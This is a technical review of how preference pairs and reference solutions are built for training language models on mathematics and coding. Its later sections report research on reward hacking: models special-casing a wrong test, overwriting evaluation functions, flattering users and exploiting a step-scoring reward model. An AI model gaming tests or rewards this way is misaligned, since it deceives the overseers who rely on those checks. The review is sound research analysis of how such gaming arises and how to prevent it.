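Zhang's method fixes one kind of failure, where the answer is right but a step that a program can recalculate is wrong. It doesn't help when the answer key is wrong or the notation is unfamiliar, because a response must match the key before the other checks matter. It also misses mistakes in reasoning when the arithmetic is correct. In the problem about James's letters, a response that claims he writes 12 pages a month and that a year has 52 months would pass the arithmetic check, because 12 × 52 is 624.

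The checks take about ten minutes of CPU time per round, which is negligible next to sampling and training. Their larger drawback is that they reduce the number of usable responses. If a third of the right answers to a problem fail the checks, a 10% success rate becomes 6.7%, and the chance of getting a usable pair from eight attempts drops from 0.57 to 0.42. Step checking makes the shortage of usable pairs on hard problems worse, and Zhang's software loosens the arithmetic check when fewer than 500 solutions pass. LogicGuide gives a stronger guarantee, but only for problems the model can translate into formal logic, and it doesn't cover translation mistakes.

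A rule can also reject correct answers, so *TinyV* adds a small language model that rechecks rejected responses. Gupta and Joshi report that this improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Wu and colleagues checked generated programs and tests against each other, which took 1.6 million solutions and 24 million program runs for 200,000 tasks. In a smaller comparison, training on 64,000 checked solutions gave a score 6.4 points higher than training on unchecked ones.

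A process reward model, a language model trained to score individual steps, can judge reasoning that a calculator cannot, but it can also give undeserved high scores. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model trained to maximize such scores fell from 71.1% to 31.2% on GSM8K. In another, 43% of the apparent improvement in reward disappeared when researchers reworded the responses.

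## What changes when the preferred response comes from the reference?

Checking a model's own attempts yields almost no preference pairs on problems the model rarely solves. A developer who has reference solutions can get a pair for every problem by using the reference as the preferred response or by showing it to the model as the model writes that response. The reference then not only determines which response is preferred but also contributes content to the text the model learns to produce.

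### The reference solution as the preferred text

SPIN, which always prefers the human-written response to the model's own, is the plainest case. Its pairs look like a contrast between better and worse, but at the start of a round they teach the model much the same thing as supervised fine-tuning. The first DPO update moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

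If the rejected response $y_l$ is an ordinary sample from the model, the second term averages to zero because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1. This leaves the supervised fine-tuning update on the human response, scaled by $\beta/2$. The rejected responses affect the average update only after training has changed the model. In answer-checked pairs, they affect it from the first step, because the checker selected them for being wrong and so their term doesn't average to zero.

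By the same reasoning, SPIN has a ceiling. If the model wrote exactly as the human authors do, the preferred and rejected responses would not differ on average, and training would stop.

In *SGPO*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN as a baseline for their own method. They scored models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers. SPIN moved Llama-3-8B's win rate from 7.3% to 7.5% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 5.8% to 5.5%. Ordinary DPO, on pairs that GPT-4 had scored, reached 14.3% and 9.2%. A baseline run for a competing method may not show SPIN at its best, but the preferred responses in the SPIN runs were good, so their quality alone was not enough to raise win rates much.

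One likely reason is that two writers differ in many ways unrelated to quality. Huang and Goyal tested this using responses from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to 60,000 prompts. In one dataset, they always labeled Gemma's response as preferred because Gemma is the stronger model overall. In the other, a reward model chose the preferred response in each pair, and it picked Gemma's about 70% of the time. The two datasets contained the same texts and differed only in the labels on the other 30% or so of pairs.

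| Model and training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, before training | 12.6 | 10.4 | 5.41 | 8.9 |
| Reward model picks the winner | 14.1 | 11.5 | 5.52 | 10.6 |
| Gemma always wins | 13.3 | 9.0 | 5.24 | 6.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, before training | 14.2 | 15.3 | 4.66 | 10.9 |
| Reward model picks the winner | 20.0 | 21.6 | 5.01 | 13.6 |
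| Gemma always wins | 10.3 | 8.2 | 4.54 | 14.9 |

With a fixed winner, each model scored lower after training than before on three of the four measures. The trained models picked up habits that distinguished Gemma's responses from Mistral's, such as using more emojis. Huang and Goyal also had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between each model's responses before and after training. With the reward model's labels, 29% of the differences for LLaMA-2 and 34% for LLaMA-3.2 were improvements in a relevant quality, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, compared with 19% and 23% with a fixed winner.

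This experiment used general chat prompts, and neither writer was a person or the model being trained. When the reference answer to a mathematics problem is right and the attempt is wrong, the pair always contains at least one difference worth learning. But SPIN doesn't check whether the attempt is wrong, and even a wrong attempt also differs from the reference in wording, layout and length.

Huang and Goyal turn this into a score for a pair, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

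$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}.$$

The numerator grows with $r_\Delta$, the reward model's margin in favour of the winner. The denominator adds two measures of how different the responses are: $e_\Delta$, the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$, the gap between their log-probabilities under the starting model. A high score therefore means much of the difference between the responses is a difference in quality. Across the trained models, a dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval. Datasets in which both responses came from the same source had the highest scores.

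### A low loss on a solution the model would not write

When the gap in log-probability is large, the DPO loss can also make a pair look learned while the model is still very unlikely to write the preferred response. Suppose a model gives an expert's solution a log-probability of −400, and training raises it to −360 while the rejected response stays where it was. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin inside the loss is 0.1 × 40, or 4, and the loss falls from 0.69 to $-\log\sigma(4)$, about 0.02. The probability of the model writing that solution is still only $e^{-360}$, or about 1 in $10^{156}$.

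Any particular long text is improbable, even one the model wrote itself, so it is fairer to compare average probabilities per token. If the expert's solution has 200 tokens, the geometric mean of their probabilities has risen from 13.5% to 16.5%. A response of the same length that the model wrote itself might have a log-probability of −60, or 74% per token. The model is still far from writing like the expert, but the pair's weight in the gradient has already fallen to 1/28 of its initial value.

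The loss measures only change, so the starting value of −400 doesn't affect it. Improbable text is also easier to shift, because when training raises a token's probability $p$, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.9 for a token at 10% and 0.05 for one at 95%. A modest shift towards an expert's style can therefore make the loss small on many pairs at once.

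Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, saw this pattern when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on MATH with expert solutions as the winners. The loss soon approached zero, but accuracy improved only slightly. They used plain DPO, without the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues added. That term would have kept raising the probability of the expert solutions after the margin was large, so the experiment doesn't show that expert solutions make poor winners under every loss.

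### Working backwards from the answer

If the trouble with an expert's solution is that the model would never write it, the model can write the solution itself, with help. Zelikman and colleagues did this in STaR, before preference pairs were common in such work. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and asked it to reason through each training question. When it got a question wrong, they asked again with the correct answer marked in the prompt, a step they call rationalization. They kept the new reasoning if it ended in the marked answer, deleted the hint, and fine-tuned the original GPT-J on this reasoning and on the reasoning that had reached the correct answer without a hint. The resulting model wrote the reasoning for the next round.

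On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy was 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it. On GSM8K, the figures were 10.1% and 10.7%, a difference of about eight test problems. But the GSM8K comparison barely tested rationalization, because rationalized solutions covered only 0.5% of the training problems, or about 37. Presumably, GPT-J seldom produced a solution that reached the right answer, even when given that answer.

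On CommonsenseQA, training on hinted reasoning seems to have helped the model solve more questions without hints. The final training set covered 69.7% of the questions when no hints were used. With hints, it covered 86.7%, made up of 78.2% that the model had answered unaided and 8.5% that it had answered with a hint. Similarly, in arithmetic, the model without hints learned to add longer numbers only after it had mastered shorter ones, while with hints it learned several lengths at once. Sampling more attempts at a higher temperature instead of using hints produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained with neither.

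Showing the model the answer also carries risks. In one variant, the training prompts included some hints that marked an option, and the model apparently learned that the marked option was always correct. When asked where a man had waited for his wife to arrive from France, it argued for the airport and then answered "train station", the marked option. A filter that checks only the final answer accepts this response despite the contradictory reasoning.

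### Two criteria for a useful winner

STaR used only supervised fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues brought the same idea to DPO and GRPO, and tried to explain why reasoning written with the answer in view might teach more than an expert's. They call it a self-explanation. Their argument starts from the chance that the model gets a problem right, added up over every line of reasoning $c$ that it might write:

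$$\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x) = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c),$$

where $a^*$ is the reference answer. One criterion follows directly. If reasoning $c_1$ leads to the right answer more often than $c_2$, then moving probability from $c_2$ to $c_1$ increases the sum. Zhou and colleagues say that $c_1$ then carries a positive learning signal relative to $c_2$. This lets a developer rank two responses even when both end in the wrong answer.

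The other criterion is that the preferred response should be in-distribution, meaning reasonably probable under the current model. The argument for this is that a small training step on a response raises accuracy partly by making that response more likely. This part of the gain is proportional to the probability the response already had, so doubling the probability of a response the model almost never writes barely changes the model's accuracy.

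The argument is weaker for the rest of the effect, which comes from changes in the probabilities of all other responses. Zhou and colleagues treat this part as negligible for improbable samples, arguing that gradients in a space with billions of dimensions rarely align. But these changes are also how a model learns a method from one solution and uses it in others, which is the usual reason for training on a solution. The authors support their claim with a lemma about a simplified model, but the lemma as stated implies that the overlap between gradients rises, rather than falls, as an already improbable sample becomes less likely. The in-distribution criterion is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test experimentally.

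A second lemma concerns the learning signal. It states that reasoning drawn with the answer known leads to that answer at least as often, on average, as reasoning drawn without it. To prove it, let $X = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)$, the chance that reasoning $c$ ends in the right answer. Unaided reasoning has an average of $\mathbb{E}[X]$. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on the answer weights each line of reasoning in proportion to $X$, so the average becomes

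$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{\mathbb{E}[X]} = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\mathbb{E}[X]} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[X].$$

Suppose that 80% of a model's lines of reasoning have a 10% chance of ending in the right answer and the other 20% have a 90% chance. The average chance is 0.26 without the answer and 0.17/0.26, or about 0.65, when the model is given the answer. If every line of reasoning had the same chance, the variance would be zero and knowing the answer would not help.

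The proof assumes that the model samples from exactly the distribution defined by Bayes' rule. A model with the answer pasted into its prompt samples from a different distribution, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the proof that a language model cannot generate the Bayes distribution directly. One can sample from it by letting the model make many unaided attempts and keeping those that reach $a^*$. The lemma therefore applies exactly to attempts filtered this way, but only by analogy to self-explanations. A response can also easily meet the criterion without any reasoning, because stating the answer early makes that answer nearly certain.

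The measurements are somewhat more reassuring. Qwen2.5-3B gave its self-explanations a much higher probability than expert solutions, and GPT-4o rated them as having more correct steps than the model's unaided reasoning. In one example, a box holds six cards, two of them red on both sides, one red on one side, and three black on both. Someone draws a card and sees a red side, and the task is to find the chance that the other side is also red. Without the answer, the model correctly counts five red sides but attributes all five to the two fully red cards and answers 1. Given the answer, it correctly attributes four of the five to those cards and reaches 4/5, but its explanation also wrongly gives the total number of sides as six instead of twelve.

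### Self-explanations against expert solutions

For the DPO experiments, Zhou and colleagues paired each preferred response with a rejected response that the model had written from the question alone. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the self-explanations and rejected responses before training. In the online version, the current model wrote new ones at intervals. The table gives pass@4 as a percentage.

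| Model and test | Offline, self-explanation | Offline, expert | Online, self-explanation | Online, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 45.7 | 38.7 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 71.2 | 63.7 | 81.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 54.3 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 80.1 | 69.6 | 85.4 | 76.3 |

Self-explanations did better than expert solutions in seven of the eight comparisons, by 7 to 11 points. The exception is online training of Llama on MATH, where expert solutions were ahead by 3.4 points. As printed, this result contradicts the caption, which describes self-explanations as consistently better, online and offline. The two numbers may have been swapped by mistake, but they appear in the same order in both the main text and the appendix.

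Moving from offline to online training raised scores by 5.6 to 14.9 points in the expert runs, where only the rejected responses can have changed because the expert's solution stays the same throughout. It raised scores by 4.5 to 10.3 points in the self-explanation runs, where both responses in each pair were refreshed. If the main problem with expert solutions were that the gap between them and the model widens during training, fresh rejected responses should not have helped so much. Up-to-date rejected responses seem to matter at least as much as up-to-date preferred ones.

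These experiments do not compare self-explanations with answer-checked pairs, in which the winner is an unaided attempt that happened to be correct. On problems that a model solves fairly often, such a winner would meet both criteria without any hint. The case for self-explanations is strongest where unaided successes are missing, and Zhou and colleagues tested this with GRPO. They added a term to the GRPO objective that raises the likelihood of one self-explanation per problem, which amounts to a small amount of supervised fine-tuning. A comparison run used the expert's solution instead. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH test, whose problems range from level 1 (easiest) to level 5.

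| Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with self-explanations, pass@4 | 96 | 91 | 86 | 76 | 23 |
| GRPO with expert solutions, pass@4 | 95 | 89 | 83 | 65 | 12 |
| GRPO alone, pass@4 | 91 | 84 | 77 | 39 | 2 |
| No training, pass@128 | 97 | 93 | 80 | 42 | 9 |

On level 5, the model with self-explanations solved 23% of problems within four tries, compared with 2% for GRPO alone. The untrained model solved only 9% with 128 tries, so training did more than make existing successes more frequent. Expert solutions raised the score from 2% to 12%, so about half of the gain came from having any correct text to learn from, and the remaining 11 points came from self-explanations.

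The size of the gap also depends on the strength of the GRPO baseline, which may have been weak. Zhou and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B scored 44.4% on the MATH test after GRPO. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the same model at 44.7% on a 500-problem subset before any training, and at 52.1% after their own GRPO run. The advantage of self-explanations over GRPO was also smaller for a more capable model, falling from 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 5.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, although the larger model's training updated only a small set of added parameters.

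### Hints with the outcome still scored

Liao and colleagues use the reference to help the model succeed, but never tell it to imitate the result. Their method, SAGE, starts with ordinary GRPO. If none of the attempts at a problem is correct, the model reads the reference solution and writes a short hint, such as a plan of the steps. It then retries the problem with the hint in its prompt, and a program checks the final answers as usual. If the new attempts all fail, the model gets a more detailed hint, up to three levels. A hinted attempt that ends in the wrong answer still counts as a failure, whereas ExPO treats every self-explanation as a positive example.

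The hint is meant to produce a group with both right and wrong attempts, which is most likely at a success rate of 50%. A hint that makes every attempt succeed is therefore as useless as no hint.

| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.8 | 37.8 | 65.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference solutions | 8.2 | 23.2 | 41.5 |
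| GRPO | 21.9 | 41.1 | 68.7 |
| GRPO with self-written hints | 23.9 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Self-hinting improved on GRPO by 2.0, 1.2 and 1.3 points, with the largest gain for Llama, which needed the most help. Under GRPO, Llama never solved 40% of its training problems, and hints reduced that to 30%. These gains are small for a method that took 2.3 times as long to train, and GRPO was never trained for the same extra time. A faster version, which took 1.2 times as long as GRPO, gained 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points. Liao and colleagues also report each method's results from the checkpoint that scored best on the test benchmarks, which adds some noise to differences of this size.

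Fine-tuning on the reference solutions left all three models far below their starting points, even though the solutions were correct reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Length may be part of the reason, because some traces ran to nearly 8,192 tokens and the tests cut responses off at 8,096. But LUFFY, an earlier and milder method that puts one of the same solutions into each group of attempts, also left Llama and Qwen3 below their starting points and improved only Qwen2.5.

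STaR and ExPO delete the hint before training, and one of Liao and colleagues' ablations tests a similar deletion in SAGE. SAGE normally keeps the hint in the prompt during both sampling and training, and removes it only when people use the model. Trained this way on 4,500 problems that it had never solved in earlier training, Qwen3-4B averaged 59.2% on the six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy fell to 56.5% when the researchers sampled with the hint but deleted it before training. They deleted it from failed attempts as well as successful ones, so the result doesn't apply exactly to STaR and ExPO. It does suggest that training on hinted text as though it had been written without the hint lowers accuracy, even when the text itself is the same.

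### Refining a response towards the reference

SGPO, Lee and colleagues' method, applies the idea to open-ended instructions. The model answers a prompt and then, given this answer and a reference response, writes an improved version. DPO trains the model to prefer the improved version over the original. The preferred response therefore revises the model's own draft and moves only part of the way towards the reference.

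In one experiment with Llama-3-8B, Lee and colleagues kept the same rejected responses and changed only the preferred one. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.0% when the preferred response was the reference and 20.6% when it was the refined response. This is the closest these studies come to comparing the two arrangements directly, and it favours text that the model wrote itself. Closeness to the model's own writing may not be the only reason, because the refined responses may also have been better. GPT-4 Turbo preferred them to the references about 70% of the time when it compared the two as improvements on the original draft.

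The reference also contributed less than the design suggests. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose from 5.8% before SGPO to 25.2% when the model could see the reference as it refined its drafts, and to 24.1% when it could not. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on seeing a reference at that stage. A good part of it probably came from GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge on AlpacaEval. Lee and colleagues had first taught the model to refine its drafts with 12,000 to 13,000 examples from GPT-4 Turbo, using prompts from a separate dataset. In some of these examples, GPT-4 Turbo had improved the model's draft with a reference response in view, and in the others it had answered the prompt from scratch.

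### When the supervision is unreliable

All these methods assume that the reference is right. On difficult tasks, the people or models that supply it make mistakes, and so do those that compare responses. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied both kinds of error by having small models supervise larger ones. In one setting, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to GSM8K problems, many of them wrong, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned from them by supervised fine-tuning. The larger model became more accurate than the smaller one, but much less accurate than when it learned from correct solutions. The same happened with database queries and safe instruction-following.

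Ye and colleagues then tried to improve the fine-tuned model with DPO. It wrote pairs of responses, and a second small model chose the winners. Over several rounds, the fine-tuned model improved little or not at all, and sometimes got worse. DPO did help on GSM8K when an oracle compared the responses with the true answers, even though the model had started from flawed solutions, so DPO itself was not at fault. The small judge may have learned to recognise where a response came from rather than which response was better, because Ye and colleagues had trained it on pairs in which a ground-truth solution always beat a weaker model's output.

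A higher $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, gave some protection against bad comparisons, but it also prevented the large changes needed to undo errors from the flawed solutions. As a result, DPO improved accuracy only within a narrow range of settings.

Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to edit the reference texts. The judge compares each solution in the training set with one that the fine-tuned model wrote. If the judge prefers the model's version, it replaces the original, and a new model learns from the revised set by supervised fine-tuning. This improved accuracy over successive rounds and beat DPO on mathematics, database queries and instruction-following. It also did better when people working under time limits supplied the instruction-following examples and comparisons. A mistaken judgment in label refinement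 leaves a flawed solution in the training set, where a later round can still replace it, while in DPO it can push the model away from a correct response.

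## Can filtering by outcome remove the influence of a reference the writer saw?

When a model writes with the reference answer in its prompt, a natural safeguard is to keep only the responses that end in that answer, as STaR does. This filter still keeps responses that are correct because the model saw the answer, and training on them can teach habits that work only when the model already knows the answer.

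### Two doors

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a writer may look behind them before opening one. A writer who knows where the prize is opens the right door at once, while one who doesn't know looks first. Both always win, so an outcome check accepts every text that either of them writes.

Now one model is trained on each set of texts, and neither is given the prize's location. The model trained on the uninformed writer's texts learns to look first, so it always wins. The other model has no examples of looking. The writer opens the left door in half of its training texts and the right door in the other half, and nothing in the prompt indicates which door to open. The model can best match these texts by opening each door half the time, so it wins half the time. A stricter outcome check would not help, because none of the texts has a wrong outcome.

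The same check does work on a model's unaided attempts. Suppose a model looks first on 20% of its attempts and guesses on the rest. If looking always leads to a pass and guesses pass half the time, as on true-or-false questions, a third of the passing attempts include a look. A model that learns to reproduce those attempts will look 33% of the time in the next round, then 50%, 67% and 80%. Looking becomes more common because it raises the chance of success for a writer who doesn't know the answer. It makes no difference to the success of a writer who already knows the answer, so selecting that writer's successful texts doesn't favour looking.

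### Imitating an informed expert

This problem is older than language models. A robot often learns by imitating an expert program that has information the robot lacks, such as a full map of the building. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between expert and learner the imitation gap. They prove that a learner that imitates as well as possible ends up with the average of the expert's behaviour over all the situations it can't tell apart:

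$$\pi^{\text{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^{\text{teach}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big].$$

Here $S$ is the full situation, $f(S)$ is the part the learner observes, and $o$ is one such observation. The proof assumes that the learner can represent any behaviour based on its observations. In the two-door example, the learner observes the same thing wherever the prize is, so the average is an even split between left and right.

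How much this averaging hurts the learner depends on the task. In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and it can see only one cell ahead. The expert walks straight to the goal. The learner steps left or right at random until it sees an end. It then knows where the goal is and walks straight there, like the expert. If each end is 10 cells away, the learner takes 81 steps on average to see an end, compared with 9 for an agent that picks a direction and keeps to it.

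In a second example, the learner can end up with a negative average return. An agent faces $N$ doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. Of the others, one gives 2 and the rest give $-2$, and the good door changes every time. An agent that doesn't know which door is good should learn the code and get 1. The expert knows the good door and opens it, so its imitator picks at random among the doors without a code. The imitator's average return is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, which is $-0.67$ with four doors and $-1.56$ with ten.

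Rewarding the learner's own successes afterwards may not repair this. Weihs and colleagues point out that the imitator has learned never to enter a code, so it would have to find the right one by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long. It would do better without imitating first. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) also attributes the failure to exploration that the expert never demonstrates. Weihs and colleagues propose that the learner imitate the expert only where it can reproduce the expert's choice from its own observations, and learn from reward everywhere else. This did better than imitation, reinforcement learning or simple combinations of the two on a range of navigation and cooperation tasks.

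A further problem is that a model's own earlier words become part of its input. In the informed writer's texts, "I open the left door" appears only when the prize is on the left, so a model trained on them learns to predict the prize's location from that sentence. When the model generates the sentence as a guess, it predicts a prize behind the left door with near certainty, although the true chance is still 50%.

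*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this a delusion, in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. Delusions arise only when a hidden factor, here the location of the prize, influences both what the writer does and what happens next. The paper proposes training the model to treat its own actions as interventions, which are not evidence about the hidden factor. In mathematics, a deluded model would guess an intermediate value and then reason as though it had derived it.

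### Does mutual information measure the problem?

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, give the gap an exact size. They were studying on-policy self-distillation, but the same algebra applies to fine-tuning on an informed writer's texts, where the loss differs only by a constant. Let $P_r$ be the next-token probabilities of a writer who has seen reference $r$, $\bar P$ their average over the possible references, and $P_S$ the learner's probabilities. Then

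$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_r \,\|\, P_S)\big] = D_{\text{KL}}(\bar P \,\|\, P_S) + I(Y; R \mid X).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over tokens drawn from $P$. The last term is the conditional mutual information between the next token $Y$ and the reference $R$, given the question $X$ and the text so far. It measures how much knowing the reference helps predict the writer's next token. The identity follows from splitting $\log(P_r/P_S)$ into $\log(P_r/\bar P) + \log(\bar P/P_S)$ and averaging each part.

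The learner can reduce the first term on the right to zero by matching the average writer. The second term doesn't depend on the learner, so Yang and colleagues conclude that a gap remains no matter how much capacity the learner has. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) repeats this as a proven result, and *CEPO* (2026) calls the resulting information leakage irreducible regardless of implementation.

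The mutual information term in the identity measures how much informed writers differ depending on which reference they saw, so it misses any habit they all share. In the two-door example, that habit is opening a door without looking. Suppose a model starts out looking first 90% of the time and opens each door without looking 5% of the time. It wins 95% of the time. Its loss against the informed writer is $\log 20$, or 3.00. Training can remove 2.30 of this, and the remaining 0.69 ($\log 2$) is mutual information. Once training has removed the 2.30, the model never looks and wins half the time. The whole drop in win rate comes from reducing the removable part, which Yang and colleagues call the ideal objective.

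The claim that the gap is always positive also assumes that the reference is still uncertain once the question is known. Mutual information can't exceed that uncertainty, $H(R \mid X)$, which is zero if the reference is a final answer and the question has only one. Yang and colleagues argue that a question usually admits several valid lines of reasoning, and that even a single reference is uncertain to a student who can't derive it. The first argument is sound for worked solutions. The second describes a limit on what the student can compute, which does depend on capacity. Shannon entropy doesn't depend on how hard it is to derive the answer from the question.

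That limit can do just as much harm. For example, the only answer to the problem of factoring 8,051 is 83 × 97. A writer who has seen the answer can divide by 83, get 97 and note that both numbers are prime, and every step is correct. A writer who hasn't seen it might try one prime after another, or notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7². A model trained on many solutions by writers who saw the answer learns to name a divisor straight away. On a new number it will usually name a wrong one, unless it can work out the factors internally before writing. Weihs and colleagues' average then seems to apply in a modified form, to questions the learner can't tell apart with the computation available to it.

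Conversely, the mutual information can be positive and harmless. Suppose half the reference solutions to the problem about James's letters start by counting pages and half by counting letters, and the writer starts the same way as the reference it saw. A model trained on these texts will pick a starting point at random and reach 624 either way.

| Case | Mutual information | Effect on a model without the reference |
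|---|---|---|
| Two doors, writer knows the right one | $\log 2$ | Guesses, and wins half the time |
| Letters problem, two equally common methods | $\log 2$ | Uses either method correctly |
| Factoring 8,051, writer knows the factors | 0 | Names a divisor without searching for it |

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation for mathematics, gives a more useful criterion. It concludes that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when working alone. The idea comes partly from robotics, where researchers trained a driving agent with access to the exact layout of the scene, then trained a second agent to imitate it using only a camera. This worked because the second agent could recover the layout from the image. In mathematics, the student may have to reconstruct the information by computation as well as observation,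 and it must be able to do so by the point in the text where the writer uses it. For example, a model may well be able to find the factor 83 after a page of trial division, but that doesn't help if it has learned to write 83 in the first line.

### Correct code from a prompt that favoured cheating

In 2025, researchers tested whether perfectly labelled outcomes are enough to prevent a bad habit. They gave GPT-4o-mini short programming problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass the wrong test, a program had to treat that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. With a system prompt telling it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, the model hacked 28% of the time.

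To filter out the hacks, the researchers then sampled up to ten responses per problem and kept ones that a judge model found honest. They read much of the remaining set of 146 by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They then fine-tuned the model on these honest solutions, but deleted the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than it had before training. When they kept the system prompt during training, the model hacked less than before training.

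The final code in the training set was honest, but the reasoning before it still showed the influence of the deleted prompt, and training reinforced both. Half of the responses mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. One response discussed building "a simple conditional structure" to get around incorrect tests before giving a correct function.

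Other researchers raised several objections:

- **Selection of problems:** Filtering might have left mostly problems that are hard to hack, on which talk of hacking goes with honest code. The ten samples per problem reduce this concern, since they often yielded an honest solution even where hacks were common, but they don't eliminate it.
- **The missing ablation:** Nobody trained on the code alone, without the reasoning. Several commenters expected most of the effect to disappear in that case, which would place the cause in the visible text.
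- **An uneven comparison:** The researchers reported that honest solutions without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. But the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so the model may have learned to hack only when told to.
- **The starting rate of hacking:** The same data increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. For a model that already thinks about cheating, examples that end honestly may be an improvement.

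The last objection limits the result but doesn't overturn it. In every model tested, deleting the system prompt before training led to more hacking than keeping it. Because the effect appeared in all of them, it is unlikely to depend entirely on hidden statistical traces in the text, which tend to pass only between closely related models. The researchers thought this mechanism was almost certainly not why leading models cheat on tests. Their experiment shows that an outcome filter can fail to remove the influence of the writer's prompt, in one small coding dataset where much of that influence was visible in the text.

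### Reversing the prompts

Responses written under a strict prompt might give a model good habits, if those written under a permissive prompt can give it bad ones. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (ICML 2026) applies this idea. The model writes under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then presents the response as an answer to a prompt that permits misbehaviour. The method leaves the flawed scoring rule unchanged. It stopped models from learning to special-case code, overwrite evaluation functions, flatter users and sacrifice quality to meet the evaluation criteria.

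One version of the coding experiment again included a wrong test, but this time selected the responses that passed the most tests, which favoured hacks. Ordinary training on the selected responses made GPT-4.1-mini hack more. The best results came from telling the model never to hard-code test cases when it wrote the responses, then training on them with a prompt to do anything to pass. In a separate experiment with chat responses, using the same prompt for writing and training increased gaming of the criteria, whether the prompt encouraged gaming, discouraged it or didn't mention it. Results improved only when the training prompt was more permissive than the writing prompt.

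These results support the idea that a model learns from the difference between the two prompts as well as from the selected outcomes. However, the method somewhat weakened models' ability to follow instructions in some settings, presumably because it trains them on responses that don't do what the prompt asks. In an experiment on deception, the team later found that random prompts worked about as well because of a side effect of GRPO's cap on updates, so the method's success there is weak evidence that the meaning of the prompts mattered.

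The closest equivalent in mathematics would be to let the model write solutions without seeing the answer and then train with the answer in the prompt. That might teach it to derive results it could copy, but it would provide no correct responses to problems the model can't solve alone.

### Mentions of hints the model never received

One sign of a writer's influence is a model that refers to a reference it doesn't have. Yang and colleagues found this after on-policy self-distillation with full worked solutions. In one response, the trained model cited what "the reference solution says" and returned to its own calculation because the two didn't match, although its prompt contained no reference solution. Mentions of a reference solution increased over 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The mentions also increased in two variants that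 trained on a single token at each position instead of the full set of token probabilities.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to noise in individual updates. Each reference shifts the student in its own direction, and although these shifts average to zero, they argue that the effects can accumulate over training. But a teacher might write a phrase such as "the reference solution" whichever solution it has been shown. If so, the phrase is part of the average that the student is learning to match, and the student would learn it even without noise.

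Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, found no such increase in a different setting. They trained models as customer-service agents that look up and change orders by calling software tools. The hints came from a stronger model's successful runs and either listed its tool calls, with or without the details entered into each call, or summarised the run in words. The same weights served as both the teacher, which saw the hint, and the student, which did not. They counted responses containing any of ten words and phrases, such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged information".

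When the model had the hint in its prompt, the share of responses with these words rose during training for all three kinds of hint. The share did not grow meaningfully over 300 steps when the researchers tested Qwen3-8B without hints. Their main runs included a small penalty for using the words. This may have helped, but in a direct comparison the penalty only slightly reduced mentions during training and did not noticeably change task performance.

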